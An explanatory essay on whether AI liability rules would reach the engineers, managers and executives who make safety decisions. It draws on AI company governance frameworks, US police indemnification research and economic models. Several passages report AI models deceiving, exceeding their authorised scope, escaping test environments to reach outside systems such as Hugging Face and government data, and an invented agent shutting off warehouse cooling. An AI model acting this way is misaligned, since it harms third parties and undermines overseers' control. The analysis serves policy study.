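# Whether AI liability rules would reach the people who make safety decisions

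## Who makes safety decisions at an AI company, and what stands between them and a lawsuit

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system injures someone, damages property or causes some other loss. The defendant is usually a company, but before the system caused harm, an engineer, manager, executive or director chose how much to test it, which safeguards to fund and whether to release it. These choices are *safety decisions* because they change how much risk the system poses, and the people who make or approve them are the *decision-makers*. Lawyers and policy writers disagree about whether liability rules would affect those people or only their employer's finances.

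Sceptics expect liability to stop at the company, much as US police officers almost never pay when courts hold them liable. Others think company liability is enough, because a firm that stands to lose money will make its staff careful. A third group wants individuals to be personally accountable for their safety decisions.

### The legal terms

A plaintiff, the person who sues over an injury or loss, usually asks for damages, which is money to compensate for the harm. To win a *negligence* case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Some American courts judge reasonableness with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts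 use the estimates a reasonable person would have made at the time, so a disaster does not by itself prove carelessness.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant who took every sensible precaution is still liable if the plaintiff proves that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, and the employees stay liable too. Under the *personal participation rule*, officers and employees are liable for wrongs they themselves commit or direct, even when they act for a company. A chief executive is not vicariously liable for an engineer's mistake, because the engineer's employer is the company. A plaintiff who wants the chief executive to pay has to show that the chief executive committed or directed a wrong.

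An *immunity* is a legal bar that defeats a claim whatever harm the defendant did. Some AI bills would create an immunity called a *safe harbour*, which a company earns by meeting conditions such as publishing a safety plan. *Indemnification* applies once a claim has cost an individual money, and means that the employer pays that person's legal costs, settlement or judgment.

### Who recommends, who approves and who can overrule

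People at different levels of a company make different kinds of safety decisions. Engineers build the tests and safeguards. Managers decide how much time, staff and computing power the engineers get for them. Executives (the chief executive and senior officers) run the company and approve major steps. Directors sit on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and otherwise oversees the company from a distance.

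OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the most explicit published chain of approval. Staff run automated tests on a new model and report the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff compile a Safeguards Report on the protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger safeguards.

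OpenAI's safety advisory panel can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the panel, so the panel cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and call for reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, and the business must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions.

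OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the panel and the panel's decision and reasoning. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can demand such records before trial. The documents could show who knew of a risk and who accepted it, which is most of what a plaintiff needs for a claim against an individual.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes two companies responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. Several officers, including the Head of Safety Systems and the General Counsel, may propose changes to the text, but OpenAI does not make any of them legally responsible for compliance. For release decisions, the document refers to the older framework, which gives one person the final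 say.

OpenAI is rewriting that older framework, which it considered a poor fit for the systems it now builds, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

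At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, while separate expert reviews cover the applications that run on those models (Google, 2026). Google also has a council on artificial general intelligence, whose members come from its senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind requires safety case reviews, in which a team must show that it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepMind conducts these reviews before external launches and, once a model reaches certain capability levels, before large internal rollouts.

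The April update to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analyst's review, calls that section thin and faults the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. A plaintiff looking for the person who approved a Google model would start with a committee and then have to identify the person within it.

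Anthropic has put more of its recent effort into outside checks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the company writes Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect Anthropic directors, gained a role in that process in April. It can request an external review, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. The April changes did not give it a veto over releases.

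Earlier versions of the policy constrained the company more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the fixed trigger for a pause with more flexible responses. Semafor reported one executive's reasoning that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

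Under a fixed trigger, a decision-maker who continued past the line would have broken the company's own rule, and a plaintiff could show a jury that rule as evidence of carelessness. The change to flexible responses leaves more to judgment, so the plaintiff has to argue that the judgment itself was careless. That is harder, though it is clearer that somebody exercised judgment.

Leaders at different companies can respond differently to similar risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were solid enough to carry on. Neither company was following a regulator's order.

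### Two examples from 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

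Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the choice but objected that a private company with strong financial reasons to ship should not be the one to decide. Under the published procedure, the chief executive or a delegate had the final say. Jain publicly explained the decision but may not have made it.

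Earlier the same month, OpenAI had made the opposite decision about a related model. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 even though, as it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), this was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release. Shelving a model gives an outside victim nothing to sue over, but if Astra's protections failed and someone suffered a loss, the choice to launch with them would be the safety decision at issue.

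The summer's testing incidents involved safety decisions much further down the company. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, some of them reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) identified one as GPT-5.6 Sol and another as an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Jackson wrote of a flood of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had targeted outside organisations, including one that reached Australian government medical data.

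Afterwards OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research test environments, their network access and the permissions it grants, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking skill as grounds for the stronger safeguards. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring checks every token, the small chunk of text that a model handles at each step, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power.

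That burden is B in Learned Hand's negligence formula, and someone at OpenAI with control of a budget could have accepted it earlier. It is less clear who should have. One person gives final approval for a release, but many people shape a test environment. Engineers configure the network, managers choose which runs to monitor, and executives decide how much computing power to spare. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release, and the Hugging Face failure belongs to the research stage. OpenAI now says that developers should complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It was still preparing the framework for this when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September. Such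 documents would extend the paper trail back to the stage where these incidents began.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

Whether a liability rule affects a decision-maker depends on what happens at five points.

1. Can the injured party sue the person, as well as the company?
2. Does an immunity defeat the claim?
3. Who pays the damages and the legal costs?
4. What happens to the person inside the company?
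5. Does the prospect of all this change the decision beforehand?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Larkfield, an AI company, is testing how well an unreleased agent can find security flaws. Adeyemi, an engineer, notices that the test machines can reach the open internet, and asks in writing for a week's delay and $400,000 to isolate them and monitor the tests. Moss, who manages the testing programme, refuses because a launch is close. Hale, the chief executive, approves the schedule from a summary that doesn't mention the internet access. During a test, the agent gets into the controls of a cold-storage warehouse and shuts off the cooling, and $6 million of medicines spoil. The owner sues Larkfield, Moss and Hale for negligence.

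Larkfield is easy to hold liable, since vicarious liability makes it responsible for Moss's carelessness. Moss could plausibly be personally liable for refusing the fix, although Moss's lawyers will argue that a manager owes a duty of care to the employer and not to a stranger who owns a warehouse. If the court accepts that Moss owed the owner a duty, much depends on P, the chance a reasonable manager would have given such an accident. At one in ten, the expected loss is $600,000 and the $400,000 precaution was worth buying, but at one in twenty the expected loss is $300,000 and the refusal looks defensible. A statement like Pachocki's, that a company underestimated its model, would help Moss argue that the risk looked small, but the owner could reply that somebody should have measured it. Hale never saw the warning, and holding the top job is not a wrong in itself. Plaintiffs have nonetheless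 named a chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI, in real lawsuits.

Without a safe harbour, the case goes to trial. If the state has one and Larkfield has published a plan that satisfies it, the outcome depends on whom the statute protects. If it protects developers and their employees, the claim fails against all three defendants, whatever Moss did. If it mentions only developers, the claim fails against Larkfield but not against Moss, a strange result that probably no legislator intended.

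The jury awards $6 million against Larkfield and Moss together. In many states the owner may collect the whole sum from either of them. Moss has savings of perhaps $300,000, so the owner collects from Larkfield or its insurer. If the owner did pursue Moss, corporate law would in most circumstances let Larkfield indemnify its manager. Moss's *out-of-pocket payment*, the money that leaves Moss's own assets without reimbursement, is zero.

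The court does not control what Larkfield then does with Moss. Larkfield could dismiss Moss, withhold a bonus or hand the testing programme to someone else. It could also do nothing. The launch was on time, and Moss's superiors may think they hired a manager to refuse delays.

All of this comes too late to save the medicines. The decision that matters for safety came when Adeyemi's request reached Moss, who was weighing a certain delay of one week against an unlikely accident whose losses would fall on someone else. The prospect of a lawsuit would change that decision only if Moss expected to lose something by it, such as a job, a reputation, or months spent giving evidence. Larkfield could change it without any suit against Moss, by charging accidents to the testing budget or by requiring Hale's signature before anyone runs an agent on open machines. Fear of being sued personally can also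 reduce safety, because a manager in Moss's position might tell engineers to stop putting warnings in writing, or cancel tests that would have found a real danger.

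## The view that liability stops at the institution, and what policing shows

In the Larkfield example Moss paid nothing, as a sceptic about AI liability would predict. On the sceptical view, a court can hold a person liable without changing what that person does next time, because the employer pays the victim, charges the cost to an account that the people responsible never look at, and carries on as before.

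Researchers have tested this idea closely in US policing. The law there seems to count against the sceptic's view, because it targets individuals. Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights statute, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, and the officer is usually the main defendant. Cities are not vicariously liable in these suits. Since *Monell*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff who wants damages from the city has had to prove that the city's own policy, custom or poor training and supervision caused the violation. From these rules alone, one would expect officers to pay most of the damages. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied whether they do.

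### Qualified immunity

Some claims fail because of *qualified immunity*, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Except when the violation is obvious, a plaintiff usually needs a controlling earlier decision, or a consensus of cases, that condemned similar conduct. An officer can therefore violate the Constitution and owe nothing because no court had yet ruled on similar facts. Since 2009, judges have also been free to dismiss a case on this ground without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional. When they do, the next plaintiff still has no precedent to cite.

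The Supreme Court has described qualified immunity as protecting "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". Its main justification is that officers who feared paying damages themselves would hesitate to do their jobs. In *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) traced the sources for that claim through eleven of the Court's opinions and found other opinions, legal treatises and law review articles, but no empirical study supporting it.

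Estimates of how often the defence succeeds used to conflict. One scholar, working from published decisions, found that courts rejected it only about 20% of the time. Another, who studied suits against federal officers, found that it mattered very little. Published decisions probably exaggerate its importance, since judges tend to write opinions when a legal point is in dispute. Schwartz's 2017 article, *How Qualified Immunity Fails*, used court dockets instead, covering 1,183 suits against state and local police in five federal court districts. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of those suits, and courts dismissed 38 of the 979 (3.9%) on that ground.

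The 3.9% figure covers only the suits that people filed. Lawyers turn down cases they expect to lose, and a plaintiffs' lawyer in El Paso, Texas, told Schwartz that many colleagues there turned away police cases because the federal judges were so hostile to them. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many victims the doctrine keeps out of court, but it does show that in filed suits, immunity is seldom the reason an officer doesn't pay.

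### Who paid between 2006 and 2011

For *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz sent public records requests to the seventy largest law enforcement agencies in the country. She asked how much plaintiffs had received in cases closed over a six-year period, how much of that officers had paid, and how much juries had awarded in *punitive damages*, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. Agencies lost or ignored many of the requests, but after more than a year of follow-up, 44 of the seventy had supplied usable answers. Schwartz then wrote to seventy small and mid-sized departments, chosen at random, and 37 replied. The 81 agencies ranged from New York City's, with over 36,000 officers, to a one-officer department in Waterloo, Nebraska, and together they employed almost a fifth of the country's police.

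In the 44 large jurisdictions, plaintiffs received a total of $735,270,772 in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers had to contribute in 37 to 39 of those cases, or about 0.41%, and paid between $151,300 and $171,300, or roughly 0.02% of the money. In the smaller departments, governments paid at least $9.4 million and officers paid nothing.

| Agency | Officers who had to contribute | Amount | Share of the agency's civil rights payouts |
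|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Police | 35 | $114,000 | 0.03% |
| Cleveland Police | 2 | $37,000 | about 1% |
| Los Angeles Police | 1 | $300 | 0.0008% |
| Jacksonville Sheriff | 0 or 1 | $0 to $20,000 | at most 1.7% |
| Illinois State Police | 0 or 1 | unknown | unknown |
| 39 other large agencies | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| 37 smaller agencies | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The uncertain rows reflect gaps in the agencies' records. At least nineteen of the large jurisdictions kept no formal record of who had contributed, so their staff answered from memory. A Jacksonville official recalled one case but not its date or the exact sum. Ten could not separate civil rights cases from car accidents and employment disputes, so Schwartz estimated their civil rights spending from the proportions elsewhere. These are real weaknesses, but only very large errors would change the result. Even if officers had paid ten times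 what the agencies reported, governments would still have paid 99.8% of the money.

When officers did pay, the median contribution was only $2,250 and the largest was $25,000. Schwartz calculated that a New York officer had a 1 in 308 chance of contributing to a settlement over a twenty-year career.

Juries in the 81 jurisdictions awarded punitive damages in twenty cases, for a total of $9.3 million, which judges cut to just under $4 million. No officer paid any of it, although punitive damages are meant to punish the wrongdoer. The $300 in the table is a punitive award against a Los Angeles officer whose tight handcuffs had caused nerve damage. The city's lawyer did not want to petition the city council over so small a sum. The plaintiff's lawyer offered to drop the $300 if the department improved its handcuffing training, but the city's lawyer refused, and nobody collected the money.

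### When the rules barred payment, or the officer had committed a crime

Before Schwartz's study, some scholars had concluded from the varying state and local rules on indemnification that officers ran a real risk of paying damages themselves. Many of these rules exclude malicious or reckless conduct, and some exclude punitive damages, but Schwartz found that the exclusions made almost no difference to whether officers paid.

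El Paso had the strictest policy in the study. A city attorney told Schwartz that the city never indemnified its officers, but it paid $279,000 to settle sixteen cases against them because settling cost less than defending the cases. In Las Vegas, where the policy excluded wanton and malicious acts, a jury awarded $175,000 in compensation and $5,000 in punitive damages against one officer. After an appeals court upheld the verdict, the parties settled for $400,000, and Las Vegas paid all of it. Oklahoma City could not lawfully pay punitive damages, so everyone involved agreed to cancel the judgment against two officers and enter a new one against the city. The new judgment covered the original compensation and legal fees but left out the $2,000 in punitive damages. Prince George's County, Maryland, paid a $50,000 punitive award in violation of its own policy.

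New York City is not allowed to indemnify staff for intentional or reckless wrongs. Juries awarded more than $2.8 million in punitive damages against its officers in six cases, but the city paid three of the awards outright and settled the other three cases after trial on terms that cancelled the awards.

Some officers who lost their jobs or went to prison still paid nothing towards civil settlements, although scholars had also guessed that such officers would have to pay out of their own pockets. Denver police fired three officers after the beating of a 16-year-old that broke his ribs and lacerated his liver. The city paid $885,000 and the officers paid nothing. In Atlanta, officers killed a 92-year-old woman in an illegal raid on her home, then planted marijuana there. Three went to federal prison, and a court ordered them to pay $8,180 in restitution for the cost of her burial, but the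 city paid the whole $4.9 million civil settlement. An Albuquerque officer was sentenced to 15 years in prison after raping a woman in his patrol car, and he too paid nothing towards a $1 million settlement.

The Massachusetts case in Schwartz's article shows how an employer can end up paying even after it refuses to indemnify an employee. An off-duty state trooper assaulted a man outside a bar and pleaded guilty. The state refused to indemnify the trooper, and an arbitrator awarded the victim more than $400,000. The trooper then signed over to the victim any right to indemnification in return for release from the debt. The victim sued the state, which eventually paid $580,000. The state's refusal had given the victim and the trooper a common interest in making the state pay.

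Los Angeles County showed signs of taking a harder line. Its board refused to cover a $405,000 verdict against three sheriff's deputies who had assaulted a jail inmate. That was more than officers in all 81 jurisdictions combined had to pay in six years. The deputies, who had declined to testify at the trial, sued the county, and the dispute was unresolved when Schwartz wrote.

Governments benefited in court from the possibility that an officer might have to pay. In a California case, a jury awarded about $4 million in punitive damages against two Highway Patrol officers, who had testified about their limited means. After the trial, the agency decided to indemnify them, but they still argued on appeal that the jury should have weighed their finances. The appeals court cut the punitive damages to $55,000, partly because the original sum would have ruined them. The parties then settled the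 whole case for $2 million, which the agency paid. Schwartz calls the evidence for such tactics anecdotal, but the incentive is clear, because an individual defendant with modest savings can attract a smaller award than the organisation that will actually pay.

### Whether the cost changed anything inside the department

Liability could improve policing even if officers never pay, as long as the department loses money and reacts. Most commentators believed that cities paid settlements out of general funds, and many suggested charging the police budget instead. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016) tested both the belief and the suggestion. In the 100 jurisdictions that explained how they covered the cost of police lawsuits, half of the law enforcement agencies contributed something (36 of the 62 large ones and 14 of the 38 smaller ones).

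Paying settlements from the police budget did not always put financial pressure on the police, however. Nineteen agencies paid some or all settlements directly, and Schwartz reached officials in seventeen of those jurisdictions. In seven, the city gave the police money reserved for litigation and covered any excess. Some of these agencies had to return or save whatever they didn't spend. Chicago's police department received about $16.5 million a year for lawsuits from 2012 to 2014, but the lawsuits cost over $52 million a year. The city covered the difference, and a spokesman told Schwartz that the department did not have to cut overtime or equipment. A former city lawyer recalled that when judgments against the police rose, there was less money to screen poor children for lead poisoning.

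In the other ten, lawsuits took money the agency wanted for other things. The Illinois State Police had $50,000 a year for settlements and judgments but paid about $3 million, and it took the difference from money meant for cars and computers. The Minnesota State Patrol put off equipment purchases and left posts unfilled. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department overspent its litigation allowance by an average of $3.5 million a year and drew on other parts of its budget.

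Another group of agencies paid yearly contributions into a fund shared by the whole city, county or state, usually at a rate based on past claims, so in theory an agency with fewer lawsuits would pay less. Yet Raleigh, North Carolina, raised the police budget by exactly the amount of the charge, and Tucson, Austin and Seattle did much the same. But in Albuquerque, officials were likely to refuse extra money when claims raised the charge, and to tell the department to cut back elsewhere. Counting both arrangements, at least thirteen agencies that did not rely on outside insurance told Schwartz of real pressure on their budgets. Many small departments do rely on insurers, which sometimes demand changes before renewing a policy.

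The view that liability stops at the institution therefore holds for many police departments but not for a sizeable minority. Nobody in those interviews could establish whether the pressure made policing better. Schwartz calls this the hardest link to test and describes the evidence on it as sparse. Some officials said liability costs had pushed them to reduce risk, while others said they would have done so anyway. *Police Indemnification* gives one encouraging example from outside policing. New York's public hospital corporation started managing its risks and cut its litigation costs after the city made it responsible for its own claims. Lower litigation costs do not necessarily mean fewer injuries, though, since a hospital can also save money by fighting claims harder.

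### Two replies to the sceptic

Lawsuits can bring out information as well as money. A plaintiff's lawyers can question officers under oath, force a city to hand over documents and publicise what they learn, and a chief might discover a pattern of misconduct that no internal report had recorded. Legal scholars generally accept that suits can work this way. Memphis charges settlements to the division responsible, partly so that managers notice how much their staff's conduct costs.

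But most departments did not follow their lawsuits closely, so they could pay out millions without learning anything from them. Only twelve of the seventy large agencies could tell Schwartz from their own records what lawsuits had cost and whether officers had contributed. Eighteen of the largest cities and counties had no record in any office of what they spent on police suits in a given year. Schwartz's earlier research had found that few departments tracked which officers had been sued or what the allegations were.

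The second reply is that officers may dread a lawsuit even though they will not pay. A defendant may lose days to depositions, have to explain the case to a mortgage lender, or worry about promotion. Some officers also overestimate the financial risk, and their employers can add to the worry. The risk manager of San Bernardino County, California, regularly sent officers a letter reserving the county's right to stop covering them. When anxious officers called, the manager told them the letter was a formality and the county would pay. John Jeffries, a law professor who taught police at the FBI Academy for years, was struck by how much officers hated being sued even when they were sure they would not have to pay.

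It is less clear whether that dislike changes what officers do. In a 1995 survey of fifty Pennsylvania officers, 62% believed that civil suits deter police. But when asked what they think about when stopping a car or dealing with someone in person, 87% of the state police, 95% of the municipal police and all of the university police did not list lawsuits among their top ten thoughts. A later study in Cincinnati surveyed officers and observed thousands of their encounters with the public. It found that concern about liability did little to restrain officers who were inclined to be aggressive, and that officers who had already been sued were more aggressive than those who had not.

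Aggressive officers attract more lawsuits, so the Cincinnati comparison cannot show how being sued affects officers' conduct. Surveys taken under qualified immunity also cannot show how officers would act without it. A stronger design than either would follow the same departments before and after a large payout or a change in who pays. Still, the surveys and the Cincinnati observations weaken the claim, on which the Supreme Court relied, that fear of lawsuits paralyses officers. In an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Schwartz argued that all available evidence indicates that qualified immunity fails to serve its stated purposes.

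The opposing argument is that immunity and indemnification depend on each other. According to Schwartz (2021), in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism All the Way Down*, the law professors Aaron Nielson and Chris Walker contend that cities and states agreed to indemnify their officers because qualified immunity limited the expense. If courts abolished it, filings and payouts would rise so sharply that governments would face upheaval. The 3.9% figure is evidence against the idea that the doctrine prevents a surge in litigation, but it isn't decisive because it doesn't count suits that lawyers never file. Schwartz had accepted part of the argument in 2014, writing that if immunity became weaker, courts might tighten other rules, cities might settle less often, and some might stop indemnifying so many officers.

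### Colorado's compromise

Simply ending indemnification would not help much either. The officers in Schwartz's study would have owed more than $730 million. In New York alone, 26 civil rights cases ended in payments of more than $1 million each, and a single officer could go bankrupt over a fairly minor error that caused a serious injury. Most victims would never collect. Schwartz preferred something closer to the practice in New York and Cleveland, where officers occasionally paid a few thousand dollars and the city paid the rest. Plaintiffs' lawyers in New York said the city's comptroller, who must approve settlements, pushed for officers to contribute when investigators had confirmed misconduct.

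Colorado wrote a version of this into law in June 2020, in the Enhance Law Enforcement Integrity Act. People can now sue officers in state court for violating rights under the Colorado constitution, and officers cannot use qualified immunity as a defence to those claims. The employer must normally pay the judgment or settlement, but if it determines that the officer did not act on a good-faith and reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, the officer personally owes 5% of the total or $25,000, whichever is less. If the officer cannot pay that share, the employer must cover it. An employer may generally refuse to indemnify an officer convicted of a crime for the same conduct.

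On a $20,000 payout, the New York median in Schwartz's data, the officer would owe $1,000. That is also the median amount that New York and Cleveland officers had to contribute in ordinary cases of false arrest, unlawful search or excessive force. The cap takes effect at payouts of $500,000, so the officer owes a smaller percentage of larger payouts. On a $5 million settlement, it is half of one per cent. A penalty this small is meant to be felt, and perhaps to mark the officer's record, without ruining anyone.

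The trigger is weak because the employer decides whether its own officer acted in bad faith, and a finding of bad faith may embarrass the department, antagonise the police union and help other plaintiffs. New York City had to make a similar judgment about recklessness, and for at least fifteen years it paid every punitive award against officers it represented.

### How far the analogy extends to AI companies

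Applying any of this to AI developers relies on analogy, and the analogy is more useful for predicting what an employer does after a judgment than what its staff do beforehand.

The pressures on payment look much the same. A plaintiff wants to collect from whoever has the most money, the employee wants protection, and the employer wants the case to end. Even a warehouse owner who was furious with Moss would probably prefer a settlement with Larkfield. The police evidence also suggests caution about any contract or statute that merely forbids a company to pay for its managers. Las Vegas and Oklahoma City had similar rules, but the parties best placed to enforce them had agreed on a way around them.

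Larkfield, like Chicago, could also pay the settlement from a central legal budget. The testing programme would then lose no money, and its next manager would have the same reasons Moss had to refuse a week's delay. Charging the settlement to the testing budget would change little unless Larkfield, like Albuquerque, was also reluctant to top that budget up.

Section 1983 does not make cities vicariously liable for their officers, so a plaintiff who cannot prove a bad city policy has to win against the officer to get anything. By contrast, vicarious liability lets the warehouse owner sue Larkfield alone, without mentioning Moss. AI litigation may therefore produce fewer findings against individuals than police litigation does, regardless of who pays.

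Another difference is that city officials spend taxpayers' money and answer to voters, who may care more about crime than about settlements. Payouts are also small relative to public budgets. The Los Angeles County sheriff's civil rights payouts were about $8.9 million a year, or 0.30% of the department's budget. A company's losses fall on its shareholders, who can sell their shares or replace the board, and that ought to make executives more attentive to losses than a mayor is. How much more depends on the size of the loss relative to the company, since six million dollars would be a crisis for a start-up but barely noticeable at Google.

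The pattern of harm differs too. New York paid out in 6,887 police civil rights cases in six years, with a median payout of $20,000. A city with that many cases could work out which precincts and practices produce them. Serious AI accidents may be rare and very large, and a developer could go years without a claim while taking a risk that eventually bankrupts it. A clean record might reflect care or luck, and a manager deciding on safeguards would have no series of past settlements to learn from. A city can also borrow or raise taxes to pay a judgment it cannot otherwise afford. Inkster, Michigan, a town of about 25,000 people, added an average of $178 per household to its property taxes to cover one $1.37 million police settlement. A company that cannot pay goes into bankruptcy, and the victims share whatever is left.

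Policing and AI differ most in immunity. Judges created qualified immunity for public officials, and in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to the guards of a private prison, partly because private employers carry insurance and are likely to cover their staff. An engineer at an AI company therefore starts without it, and a legislature would have to create any comparable protection, in the form of a safe harbour. Police officers can lose qualified immunity if they repeat a practice that a court has already ruled unconstitutional, whereas a safe harbour that depended only on publishing and following a safety plan would cover repeated accidents of the same kind as fully as the first.

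## The view that making the company pay is enough

A supporter of company liability can accept nearly all of the police evidence and still expect lawsuits to make AI companies careful, because a company has no city to pay its settlements. On this view, a company that expects to pay for accidents will tell its staff which precautions to take, reward those who take them and dismiss those who don't, so the injured person never has to sue an engineer or an executive.

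The current form of the argument, set out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), is that a company that may have to pay has a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before it releases a powerful system. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that AI companies are best placed to find the right precautions, from changing a system's basic design to attacking their own models before release. On this view, a legislator doesn't need to know which engineer should do what, because the company may lose its own money if it gets this wrong.

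### Why economists put the liability on the employer

Lewis Kornhauser published one of the first economic models of vicarious liability in 1982. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compared it with a rule that makes only the employee liable. If employees could pay any judgment and bargain easily with their employers, the choice between the two rules would hardly matter. A liable company could have its employees promise to reimburse it, and a liable employee could insist that the company cover the cost.

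Most employees can't pay, however. Moss, the manager in the Larkfield example, has about $300,000, and the warehouse owner lost $6 million. If Moss alone were liable and the chance of an accident were one in ten, Moss and Larkfield together could expect to avoid $570,000 of the loss, a tenth of the $5.7 million that Moss could not pay. Moss would take too little care, and Larkfield would run too many tests because they would look cheaper than they are. Vicarious liability makes Larkfield responsible for the $5.7 million.

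Larkfield then has to control Moss. If it can easily check what Moss does, it can forbid tests on open networks and dismiss Moss for disobeying. If it can't, it can only punish Moss after an accident, and Sykes points out that the punishment must then be much larger. Suppose an on-time launch is worth $20,000 to Moss, and isolating the machines would remove the danger. If the penalty is certain, just over $20,000 is enough to make Moss wait. If it comes only after an accident, and the chance of an accident is one in ten, it has to exceed $200,000.

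Employers can also penalize staff in ways that courts cannot. Someone who loses a lawsuit can often clear the debt in bankruptcy and keep what they earn afterwards, whereas an employer can withhold raises and promotions for years.

An outsider may find it very expensive to work out which of a company's many employees caused an accident. Kraakman's survey of the research, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), reports that Kornhauser counted this in favour of company liability. The company can look for the person itself, or improve its training if it can't find them. Steven Shavell added that employers may know more about the risks than their staff and may judge staff conduct more accurately than a court would. Both points fit AI development, where many people shape a single test.

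### Whether staff need penalties of their own

The theory depends on employers being able to punish workers enough to make them take care. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, used an example to show how the punishment can be too weak even when the company pays for all the harm. A worker can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Taking care requires effort worth $2,000 to the worker and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $15,000. The company can't watch the worker, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold the year's wage.

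The company has to offer $32,323 to attract a careful worker. After the $2,000 of effort and the 1% chance of losing the wage, the job is worth $30,000 to that worker, the least they will accept. A worker who takes no care can expect $31,030 on the same wage, about $1,000 more. The company can't remove that difference by threatening to withhold the wage, because these figures already include that threat.

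If the state fines the worker $100,000 after an accident, the wage has to rise to $33,333 to make up for the risk. The worker then takes care, because a careful worker still ends up with $30,000 and a careless one with only $28,000. The company's expected cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state deducts the fine from the company's damages, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. A company in this position should therefore welcome penalties on its own staff.

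This works only if the fine takes something the employer could not have taken. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it does, since a person who ignores a criminal fine can go to jail, and they extend the argument to prison. They also prove that penalties on staff add nothing if the state can reach only the assets that the employer can reach. A warehouse owner who sues Moss has to collect through the civil courts, as Larkfield would, so the article supports fines on staff better than it supports lawsuits against them.

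Their model does assume that employers punish as hard as they can. Sykes cites evidence from the 1940s and 1950s that employers very rarely used their legal right to reclaim damages from staff. A suit by an outsider might therefore take money from Moss that Larkfield could take but wouldn't.

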